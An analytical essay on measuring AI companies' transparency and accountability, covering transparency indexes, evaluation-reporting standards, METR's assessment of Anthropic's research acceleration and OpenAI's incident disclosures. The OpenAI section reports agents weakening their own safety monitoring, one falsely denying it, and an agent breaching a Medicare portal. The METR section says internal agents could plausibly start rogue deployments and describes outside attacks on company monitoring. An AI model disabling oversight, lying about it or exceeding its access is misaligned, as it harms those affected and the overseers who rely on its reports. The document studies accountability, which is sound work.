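The seven companies that wrote their own reports for the 2025 index averaged 54, while the six whose reports the index team compiled averaged 25. Part of this gap comes from the method, because a company can use its report to publish something that no researcher could have found beforehand, such as a chart of the teams that work on its model. On 59% of the indicators about data, computing power and other inputs, only companies that wrote their own reports scored any points.

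Companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive in general. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as downloadable weights or terms of use. Companies with their own reports met 4.6 of the six on average, and the others met 3.5. Every company met two of the six, so only the other four distinguish between companies, and on those the averages were 2.6 and 1.5. The companies that wrote reports seem to be more open, but by a smaller ratio than the total scores suggest, and four indicators are too few to estimate how much smaller.

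Companies could still raise their scores after the first draft. AI21 Labs gained 19 points while corresponding with the team about its provisional score, nearly as much as its final 20-point lead over Anthropic. Anthropic wrote no report but engaged with the team extensively, and it finished above Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, which had all written one. IBM followed the format of the team's sample answers almost throughout. The index therefore partly measures how willing a company is to prepare for it, though such preparation isn't improper, since the facts are now public.

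The index gives companies no credit for explaining why they won't disclose something. Google argued that figures for computing power, combined with other details, could let competitors reconstruct its methods. Anthropic said the information for 27 indicators was proprietary. Both got the same zeros as a company that never replied, although a disclosure record would distinguish a reasoned refusal from silence.

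A company's cooperation may also affect its rank in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. xAI, which had stopped answering the survey, fell three places to seventh in the Summer 2026 edition, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Its practices may have worsened, but the index's experts also had less information about them.

### Open weights and paying customers

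Companies whose flagship models have downloadable weights averaged 50 in the 2025 transparency index, compared with 35 for the rest. Without IBM, the open developers' average falls to 39. Three of the best-known open developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged about 30, so releasing weights is a poor guide to what else a company discloses.

The type of customer seems to matter more. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, or 59 without IBM. The seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that mainly serve consumers averaged about 22. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building a product on another company's model takes on some of the model's risks and wants evidence about them, while someone choosing a chatbot has little use for a list of data sources. One company declined to take part because it considered this kind of transparency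 inappropriate for firms that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers are all such firms.

A company's business also determines what it must disclose to earn a point. IBM and Writer say they lack information about how much their customers use their models and for what purposes. Companies can earn credit on the index for saying so, and IBM scored 80% and Writer 100% on the usage indicators. OpenAI, which runs its own chatbot, would have to publish figures it holds, and it scored 20%. The rule is fair to companies that don't have the data, but it probably makes this part of the index easier for them.

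Mistral came last in the Summer 2026 safety index and told the news agency AFP that the framework didn't suit its open approach, NDTV reported. The complaint has some merit. Outsiders can study downloadable weights without asking, so the terms a company offers its testers matter less. But a company often can't take back released weights, which is why McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, consider thorough reports on dangerous capabilities especially important for open models. The complaint also doesn't apply to every Mistral product, since the model scored in the transparency index had closed weights.

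### One missing card

Suppose one company releases twelve models in a year and another releases two, and each fails to publish one system card. The first has missed 8% of its cards and the second 50%.

Both percentages are exact for the past year, but they are very weak predictors. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying failure rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. If each release is treated as an independent trial, the interval for one failure in twelve runs from about 0.2% to 38%, and the interval for one in two runs from about 1% to 99%. The intervals overlap so much that nobody could confidently say which company is more likely to miss the next card. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* makes the same point about test scores, where a model that answers 87 out of 100 questions correctly may be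 no better than one that answers 83.

Companies also influence how many releases are counted. A company that publishes a short card with every minor update lowers its failure rate without revealing any more about its main model. It can also dispute whether a release counts. OpenAI, for example, argued that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and needed no report. If whoever keeps the record accepts an argument like that, a company with one failure in twelve releases would instead have no failures in eleven.

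It is better to give the counts and name the missing document than to give a percentage, which treats all releases as equal. Missing the document for a flagship model, when a company has released only two models, is much more serious than missing it for a small coding model, when the company has released twelve.

### The same words for different things

Companies group and name risks differently. Most safety frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A minority also cover other subjects, such as child sexual exploitation. The frameworks also differ in how often companies test, how much safety margin they leave below a threshold, and what they promise to do if a model crosses it, which might be to pause development or to delete the model's weights.

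Companies use different labels for their tests and risk levels, which makes their disclosures hard to compare. For its July 2025 grading sheets, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Future of Life Institute had to match tests of AI research ability that one company listed under "Autonomy" with tests that another listed under "ML R&D". Someone who searched both companies' documents for "autonomy" could have wrongly concluded that the second company did no such tests. The institute's November edition has a similar mismatch for biology. Tests for the level "ASL-4" check whether a model could substantially accelerate advanced or state-scale biological research, while OpenAI classified GPT-5 as "High" capability. The labels don't show whether one level is above the other. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also finds that companies' thresholds differ substantially in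 scope, specificity and the risks they address.

Companies' scores on a test with the same name may not be comparable, because they may have used different versions of it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) found versions of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test in reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The test asks models to find problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, and its models o1 and o3 both scored 59%, so the newer model, o3, appeared no better. SecureBio later tested both on its recommended version, in which the model must pick out every correct answer, and o1 scored 35% while o3 scored 44%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation, so this was not concealment. But OpenAI's 59% can't be compared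 directly with another company's score on the harder version.

The three reports also gave different context for their results. Google DeepMind's included margins of error for its virology result but no scores for human experts, while the other two included human scores but no margins of error.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published test results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and test, only one party had reported a result, so there was nothing to check it against. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half the cases. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing from 96.5% of the results. The collection covers far more than frontier models and dangerous capabilities, so these figures describe AI testing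 in general. They still suggest that two companies' scores on a test with the same name shouldn't be compared until someone has checked how each company ran it.

### Models that the public can't use

Most comparisons start from released models, because those have public documents. Suppose two companies finish equally capable models on the same day. One releases its model after two weeks with a good system card. The other lets its staff use the model for six months and then releases it with an equally good card. A record of system cards would show that both companies published on time, even though the public knew nothing about the second company's model for half a year.

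A company that releases a model more slowly isn't necessarily less responsible, since holding a model back can be a precaution. NDTV reported that Anthropic gave its model Mythos to only a handful of trusted organisations in April 2026 because of what hackers could do with it. This was neither a public release nor purely internal use, so anyone compiling records needs a rule for classifying such cases before counting anything.

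Outsiders usually don't know how long a model was in use before its release. Only 7 of the 13 companies in the transparency index described even the stages a model goes through, such as internal use and trials with selected testers. Counts of releases would also have missed the internal research model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, although it was one of the most important models to know about that summer. California's regulators receive summaries, but these are confidential, so the public can't use them to compare companies.

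### How weights decide the winner

A company's overall transparency score depends on how much each part counts. Suppose company A scores 80 for the access it gives assessors and 40 for public disclosure, while company B scores 50 and 65. Company A ranks higher if the two parts count equally (60 to 57.5), but company B ranks higher if disclosure counts twice as much as access (60 to about 53).

| Weight of access | Weight of disclosure | Company A | Company B |
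|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60 | 57.5 |
| 45.5% | 54.5% | 58.2 | 58.2 |
| 30% | 70% | 52 | 60.5 |

Suppose company A scores 80 for access and 40 for disclosure, while company B scores 50 and 65. If *w* is the weight of access, A's overall score is 80*w* + 40(1 − *w*) and B's is 50*w* + 65(1 − *w*). The two are equal when *w* is 25/55, or about 45.5%. A leads when the weights are equal, but moving five percentage points of weight from access to disclosure puts B ahead, even if neither company changes anything.

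Even when every indicator has the same weight, topics with more indicators count for more in the total. The transparency index gives one point for each indicator, but 12 of its indicators concern how companies acquire training data and only 5 concern risks, so data acquisition counts for more than twice as much as risks. Writer's total is about double OpenAI's, but OpenAI met seven of the ten indicators about risks and safeguards, while Writer met four.

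Readers can at least test a ranking when its weights are published. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 16% for setting a risk tolerance, which means stating how much risk it would accept. Defining the tolerance counted for 80% of this mark, and OpenAI scored 20% on it. That contributes 16 percentage points, so the rest of the mark must have added almost nothing. If both parts had counted equally, OpenAI would have got about 10%. Readers can't do this kind of check on the AI Safety Index because its weights are private.

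### A common way to report tests

STREAM, a reporting standard for AI evaluations, would make it easier to tell when two companies have run the same test. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Threat relevance:** which danger the test relates to, which results would confirm or rule out a worrying ability, and an example question.
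- **Test construction:** how many questions there are, what type they are, and who or what marks the answers.
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were on, and how they tried to get its best performance.
- **Performance:** typical scores, margins of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- **Baselines:** how human experts did, or another point of comparison.
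- **Interpretation:** what the company concluded, which results would have changed its conclusion, how long it had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the company can show it to an independent party, such as a government institute, and include that party's statement in its report.

Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They combined some alternative criteria, leaving 23. At least one report met 16 of these at least partly, and 8 fully. The reports met fewer criteria for any individual test. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols but 8 of 22 for a set of biological risk questions. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's at most 5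 of 19.

No report met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, fully explained how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or specified what evidence would have overturned its conclusions. Anthropic, for example, described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing one, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

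All three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies weren't failing a standard they knew about. The three people who scored the reports had also helped write the standard, and they acknowledge that reasonable observers could disagree with some of their scores. As a check, they sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams for comment. The results are good evidence that companies could improve simply by copying one another, but they are too old and too few to rank the companies today.

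STREAM addresses inconsistent terminology and missing context, but only for chemistry and biology tests with fixed questions. It doesn't cover adversarial testing or trials that measure how much a model helps real people. It also rates how well a company describes a test rather than the quality of the test itself, so a company could score highly by clearly describing an easy test.

Reuel and colleagues offer a broader tool that covers hundreds of tests. It traces each score to the exact subset of questions and scoring rule behind it, and it collects most of the information automatically, so companies don't have to fill in another form. This would have made the two versions of the virology test easy to tell apart. But the tool can't recover settings that a company never published. Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported the same result, the outside testers provided 16.6%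 of the fields needed to repeat the test, and the developers provided none.

Neither standard makes danger levels such as "ASL-4" and "High" equivalent. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a procedure for comparing and independently auditing thresholds for cyber risk, biological risk and automated AI research. Companies could still keep stricter thresholds. Enforcing common thresholds would require an oversight body that can audit companies and impose consequences, which is much more than a reporting format provides.

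### Shared practice among governments

Government institutes are trying to make their own tests more comparable. Their network includes Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network completed its first guidance document around the time of a 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

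*Best Practice*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, distinguishes between how testers get answers from a model and how they mark them. Testers should always mark answers by the same rules, but they need not always give every model the same prompt. Using the same prompt can make a comparison unfair, because a prompt that suits one model may make another look less capable than it is. If testers want to find the most a model can do, they may have to adapt the prompt to each model and record what they changed.

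The guidance would help someone compare two assessors' scores but does little to help compare companies' openness. It is for outside evaluators, not developers, and covers only tests that software can score. It excludes adversarial testing, tests of agents, tests of how models tend to behave, and the interpretation of results. These are often the most important parts of evaluating frontier models.

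In its contribution, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada goes into more detail on reporting, asking evaluators to state a test's purpose, methods, model settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest. It also warns that overly rigid standards could encourage gaming or hold back better methods. Index designers face a similar dilemma. Fixed questions let readers compare one year with the next, but they become outdated and give companies time to learn what earns points. A sensible compromise is to keep a core of unchanged questions and report the score on that core separately. Only nine indicators in the transparency index could now form such a core.

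### One assessor at four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report addresses more of these problems than any reporting standard does. METR followed one procedure at four companies during the same four weeks and looked at internal models. It therefore applied the same standard to each company, using its own definitions rather than the companies', and release schedules didn't affect the comparison.

METR concluded from the exercise that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. No collection of system cards could have supported that conclusion.

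METR's exercise did not produce a public comparison of the companies because METR avoided inviting one. The companies could also withhold information about themselves, so the published facts may be more complete for some than for others. The private reports may contain enough information for a fair comparison. To publish that comparison, METR or another assessor would have to agree with the companies beforehand on a minimum set of facts that it could release about every company. A single assessor also brings the same blind spots to every company, which is a reason to have a second assessor repeat part of the work. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

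### Profiles and single scores

None of these remedies settles how to weigh access against disclosure, because that depends on what the reader wants to know. A profile avoids the choice by showing each part separately. Here is a partial profile from the 2025 transparency index, with the share of indicators that each company met:

| Company | Total | Computing power | Risks | Safeguards in the model | Monitoring after release |
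|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Writer | 72 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 86% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 0% | 60% | 80% | 57% |
| Google | 41 | 11% | 20% | 40% | 43% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 0% | 60% | 80% | 71% |
| Meta | About 31 | 22% | 20% | 0% | 29% |

Total transparency scores don't show which topics each company is open about. Writer discloses much more than OpenAI about the environmental impact of training, but less about dangerous capabilities.

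When two companies meet different indicators, their ranking by total score can depend on how the indicators are weighted. Google leads Amazon 41 to 39, but it met ten indicators that Amazon missed and Amazon met eight that Google missed, so a reader who cares more about Amazon's eight could fairly reverse the order. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is much more secure. Anthropic met 13 indicators that OpenAI missed, while OpenAI met only two that Anthropic missed, on bug bounties and on deleting users' data, so Anthropic would stay ahead under almost any reasonable weights.

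A profile is clearly better than a single score for comparing companies, provided that it marks unknown entries as unknown rather than counting them as zero. However, it is harder to summarize in a headline, and a company can advertise the one column in which it leads. An index that also gives a total can include its weights and show how much they would have to change before two companies swapped places.

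## Do access and disclosure show that a company is accountable?

A company can be open about every topic in a profile without being accountable to anyone. Judging accountability in Bovens' sense also requires knowing whether anyone questioned the company and whether that questioning had consequences.

In *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Jonathan Fox calls transparency "opaque" when the information is unreliable or doesn't reveal how an institution behaves in practice, and "clear" when it reveals performance and who is responsible for it. He calls accountability "soft" if the institution only has to answer questions, and "hard" if it may also face sanctions or have to pay compensation. Fox argues that opaque transparency rarely produces answers, and that answers alone don't produce sanctions. Publicity works mainly through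 shame, so it has little effect on an institution that doesn't mind embarrassment.

Fox's essay is conceptual and concerns public bodies, so it can't show how often openness leads to accountability among AI companies. But it suggests looking for answers and sanctions separately.

### METR's findings at Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published a judgement that was awkward for Anthropic, and days later Anthropic changed its public position. This is the best recent example for testing what access achieves.

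Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company can meet in two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate, so that one year brings two years' progress. For the second, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic sets this threshold itself, and its August 2026 *Risk Report* lists an updated version among recent changes to the policy.

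METR's researchers examined Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency and computing power, staff surveys and forecasts for a future model, and held about 15 interviews. They neither requested nor received the unreleased models themselves, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic withheld information in a few cases, but METR described its access to internal data as unprecedented.

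METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the current speed-up, and they confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

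The evidence METR could publish is less decisive than the headline. On Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 ran at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Brinsa, that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. Staff also reported in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since quick experiments can still wait for a training run or lead nowhere.

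METR had stronger evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on it. These terms were worse than those of METR's embedded assessment. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, explained that this project had begun well before the embedded programme and was separate from it.

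Redaction also distorted the debate that followed. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that one of the models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that, he thought the benchmark scores showed progress only about 1.4 times as fast. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR had based its conclusion mainly on other analysis, which Anthropic had redacted. METR may therefore be right about the speed-up even if Ord is right about the scores, but outside critics can't test the redacted evidence and METR can't use it to defend its conclusion.

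McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. This is a good reason not to publish the details, but a much weaker reason to keep them from a regulator or a legislature, which could read them in confidence. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should see the full report, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic.

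The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness here. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is another METR assessment, published two weeks earlier. Anthropic had a veto over that review and redacted nothing, but the reviewers had worked only from the company's internal risk report and called their review relatively lightweight. Counting redactions would make it seem the more open engagement, although METR learned far more from the other one.

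### "Less than a factor of 2"

METR also checked what Anthropic had told the public in August. In the public risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its progress, but by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97.

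The public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it was uninformative because the gap was only 1.5% of the threshold and the uncertainty was many times larger. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

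In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by then, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. California's law forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a regulator would struggle to build a case on a true statement about models whose risk the main critic also considered low.

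Access was useful here because nobody outside the company could have discovered the difference between the two versions of the report by reading only the public one. In Fox's terms, METR made an opaque disclosure somewhat clearer.

### Did METR's report change anything?

The order of events matters, because it limits what anyone can infer about cause.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes its risk report and puts the acceleration below a factor of 2 |
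| 26 October | In its first public prospectus, Anthropic warns that it may not identify a significant acceleration until after it has occurred |
| 2 November | In an amended prospectus, Anthropic adds that this has already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment and its review of the August report |
| 9 November | In the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judges that this model has not met the threshold, but calls the assessment uncertain |
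| 10 November | In a second amendment, Anthropic states that it has met the threshold |
| 30 November | Amodei announces a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model |

The documents of 9 and 10 November are consistent, because the system card concerns one model, while Anthropic based its later decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

METR's publication can't have first moved Anthropic towards the threshold, as the company had warned investors three days earlier that it might be about to meet it. METR's work could still have influenced the company, because METR's researchers had been meeting Anthropic staff since August, and Anthropic must have read METR's full report before 5 November to decide what to redact.

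The wording change has other plausible explanations. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and American securities law makes a company liable to investors for material misstatements in its prospectus. Its lawyers may have wanted the change whatever METR thought. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which reviews these filings, may have asked about the wording. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* cautions that a change between filings can reflect an SEC comment, a new business development or a management decision. New internal forecasts could also have prompted the change.

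METR showed that the public report understated the acceleration, and Anthropic changed its position soon afterwards. Nobody outside the company can yet say that METR's finding caused the change. The SEC normally publishes its correspondence with a company some weeks after finishing a review, and those letters may eventually show whether SEC staff raised the subject.

Anthropic's disclosure of the change was hard to find. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. In the second amendment, Anthropic also dropped a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Someone tracking only Anthropic's safety documents would have missed both the change and the deletion. Anthropic doesn't specify in the filing which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them, and METR lists forecasts for future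 models among the evidence it couldn't discuss.

Once the threshold is met, Anthropic's policy calls for a state it describes as "eyes on everything", in which it records critical AI development work and uses AI to look for security threats from its people and its models. The policy also calls for ambitious security research and systematic alignment assessments. On 10 November Anthropic wrote only that it was evaluating the implications and would publish further reports.

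On 30 November, Anthropic announced more concrete measures. It moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January to improve security and alignment. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), it also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, and barred any newly trained model that advances the frontier from helping to develop later ones for 14 days, except in safety work. Amodei considers a six-week delay a substantial sacrifice, because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He said that no specific security incident had prompted the delay, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic is slowing AI development*. He had already called for a slower pace on 12 September, when METR was still collecting data, so METR's findings may have had little influence on the delay.

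Even if METR did prompt the delay, Anthropic chose that measure, its length and the conditions for ending it. METR could ask questions, which Anthropic could decline to answer, and could publicly judge what it found. This is a fairly good example of soft accountability. Hard accountability would have required some other body to act on METR's findings. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review of the August report but had not used it.

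### OpenAI's incidents and the investigators

OpenAI's record in 2026 shows more clearly what outside pressure adds. By 16 October the company had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Four days later it described two more cases, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, OpenAI thought the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation for it.

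A company that wanted only to look safe would be unlikely to volunteer that its agent failed in a way it can't explain. Other researchers can now check whether their own agents fail in the same way, and it helps them more to know that the failure is unexplained than to be given a wrong explanation.

OpenAI was less prompt with some of the people affected. In June one of its agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government didn't learn of it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A count of published incidents would give OpenAI credit for this case without showing the gap of about three months before the government found out. How much of that gap is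 OpenAI's fault depends on when it discovered the breach, so a fair log needs the dates of the event, its discovery and the notice to each affected party.

Australia's government was a forum in Bovens' sense only once it knew what had happened, because it couldn't demand an explanation or change the law until then. American legislators were also asking questions by then. METR lists written testimony that its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate on 30 September about the attack on Hugging Face and wider patterns in the risks from AI agents.

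The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law in the United States, has more direct powers. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

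A subpoena isn't a finding of wrongdoing. The FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, which cover only part of what people mean by AI safety. A company that honestly describes a dangerous model, for example, deceives no one. But the FTC chooses its own questions, and a company can't end the inquiry by withdrawing an invitation, as it could with an auditor it had invited.

| Event | Who started it | Who could compel an answer | What followed |
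|---|---|---|---|
| METR's study of acceleration | Anthropic invited METR | Nobody | Public criticism; a changed position, for reasons that aren't public |
| Anthropic's statement that it met its threshold | Anthropic, in a filing the law requires | The SEC, and investors through the courts | A promise of further reports |
| Anthropic's delay in training | Anthropic | Nobody | At least six weeks' delay |
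| Breach of the Medicare portal | OpenAI's agent; the government learned months later | The Australian government | A public rebuke and plans for stricter rules |
| FTC investigation | The FTC | The FTC | Demands for documents and testimony |

Companies voluntarily provided much of the detail that the public has, including everything METR learned about the speed of research, but the obligation to answer came mostly from outside the companies. Yet the most burdensome response in the table, Anthropic's, was voluntary, which casts doubt on the view that companies act only under compulsion. It fits Fox's remark about shame fairly well, since Anthropic has built its reputation on safety and would suffer more than most from losing it.

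### The penalty for disclosure

OpenAI's 19 cases also illustrate an objection to using incident counts at all. A company that publishes 19 incidents looks worse than one that publishes none, although the second company may have had more. If readers, investors and investigators treat disclosure as an admission of wrongdoing, companies will disclose less.

In its August risk report, for example, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had failed to notice for eleven months, and its rating for the risk of non-novel chemical and biological weapons became worse in retrospect, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The gap had existed all along, but because Anthropic found and disclosed it, anyone comparing ratings between reports would think the company had become less safe. Assessors face the same problem. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen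 one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, apparently without reaching anything sensitive. A ranking of assessors by known security incidents would place METR below an organisation that had no known incidents because it never checked its logs.

A company can also avoid the penalty by not looking for incidents. This is worse than secrecy, because a company can fix the cause of an incident it conceals but not of one it never detects. It could happen without anyone giving a dishonest order, if managers kept postponing a better monitoring system that would be expensive and produce bad news.

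Suppose two companies each have 100 incidents in a year. Their published totals depend on how many incidents they find and what share of those they publish:

published incidents = actual incidents × share found × share published

Suppose two companies each have 100 incidents. The first finds 60 and publishes all of them, while the second finds 10 and publishes 5. Readers who see only the published counts would conclude that the second company is twelve times safer.

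| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 100 | 100 |
| Found by the company | 60 | 10 |
| Published by choice | 60 | 5 |
| Published if the law requires it | 60 | 10 |
| Planted test incidents caught | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Estimate of actual incidents | 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100 | 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 |

Mandatory reporting, often proposed so that no company suffers for being more candid than its rivals, doesn't correct for differences in how many incidents companies discover. California requires companies to report critical safety incidents, but the deadline runs from discovery, so a company can report few incidents because it has found few. In the example, a legal duty to report would raise the second company's total only from 5 to 10, and it would still look six times safer than the first.

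Another reply is to give companies credit for detection. An assessor could plant harmless incidents, such as an agent copying a dummy file to the wrong place, and count how many the company's monitors catch. Dividing the number of reported incidents by the share caught gives an estimate of the actual number, which in the example shows that the two companies are equally bad. The estimate is rough because the test is small. If the second company's monitors catch 2 of 20 planted incidents, their true detection rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 1% to 32%, so the company might have had anywhere from about 30 to 800 incidents. Real incidents may also be harder to catch than planted ones, especially if agents try to cover them up.

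METR tested the internal monitoring at Anthropic and, with Redwood Research, at OpenAI by attacking it, and found new vulnerabilities both times. Neither exercise produced a published detection rate, but they show that outsiders can test whether a company would notice an incident. Such a test is more informative than the number of incidents the company has announced.

Regulators can also reduce the penalty. In American aviation, a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a sanction for it. An AI regulator could similarly treat a company more leniently if it found a problem itself, fixed it and reported it in time. The leniency would need limits so that a company could not escape punishment for serious harm just by reporting it. It would also not protect the company's reputation, since journalists and customers could still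 hold a long list of incidents against it. The simplest remedy for that problem is to label each entry "detected by the company" or "detected by others".

### When assessment reassures people too much

The presence of assessors can make a company look better than it is. In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), the communication scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford list ten limits of transparency as a way of holding algorithms to account. There may be nobody with the power to act on what is disclosed. A company can hide important facts among many unimportant ones. And people can see the inside of a system without understanding it. Like Fox, Ananny and Crawford offer an argument rather than a measurement, but each of these limits has a recognisable counterpart here. METR could see inside Anthropic but had no power over it. Anthropic's August risk report is 186 pages long, which is probably necessary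 for a serious risk assessment but more than most people will read.

False reassurance is most likely when the public learns that an outsider was involved but not how limited the work was. Scholl, who expects licensed verifiers to become lenient, points out that Hadfield and Clark's version of the plan would let a verifier impose meaningful penalties on a developer, while Fathom's version would not. Under Fathom's version, a dissatisfied verifier's main recourse would be to withhold the certificate and lose the client. The public would learn from such a certificate that someone had checked the company, but not how little the verifier could have done about a bad result.

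The strongest challenge to Anthropic was a statement calling it "not a safe AI company", organised by the Center for AI Safety. It came on 18 November, eight days after Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. According to the statement, Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that the organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitment to pause. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

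Anthropic has the best overall grade in the AI Safety Index and gives METR the broadest access of any assessor. The statement doesn't dispute either fact. It objects to what the company is building and how fast, and a company can document a dangerous activity thoroughly without making it less dangerous. The number of signatures proves little by itself, especially since the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and they presumably had different reasons for signing. But the central objection is hard to answer with a transparency score. METR's findings make it more pressing, since they show that Anthropic's research was speeding up while its chief executive was calling for everyone to slow down.

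Amodei's essay of 30 November contains Anthropic's general defence, though it was not a reply to the statement. He argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. He says that since several developers can build powerful AI anyway, a company can do good by showing that responsible practices are possible and pressing its competitors to adopt them. For example, when someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He concedes many mistakes but maintains that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission, according to thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

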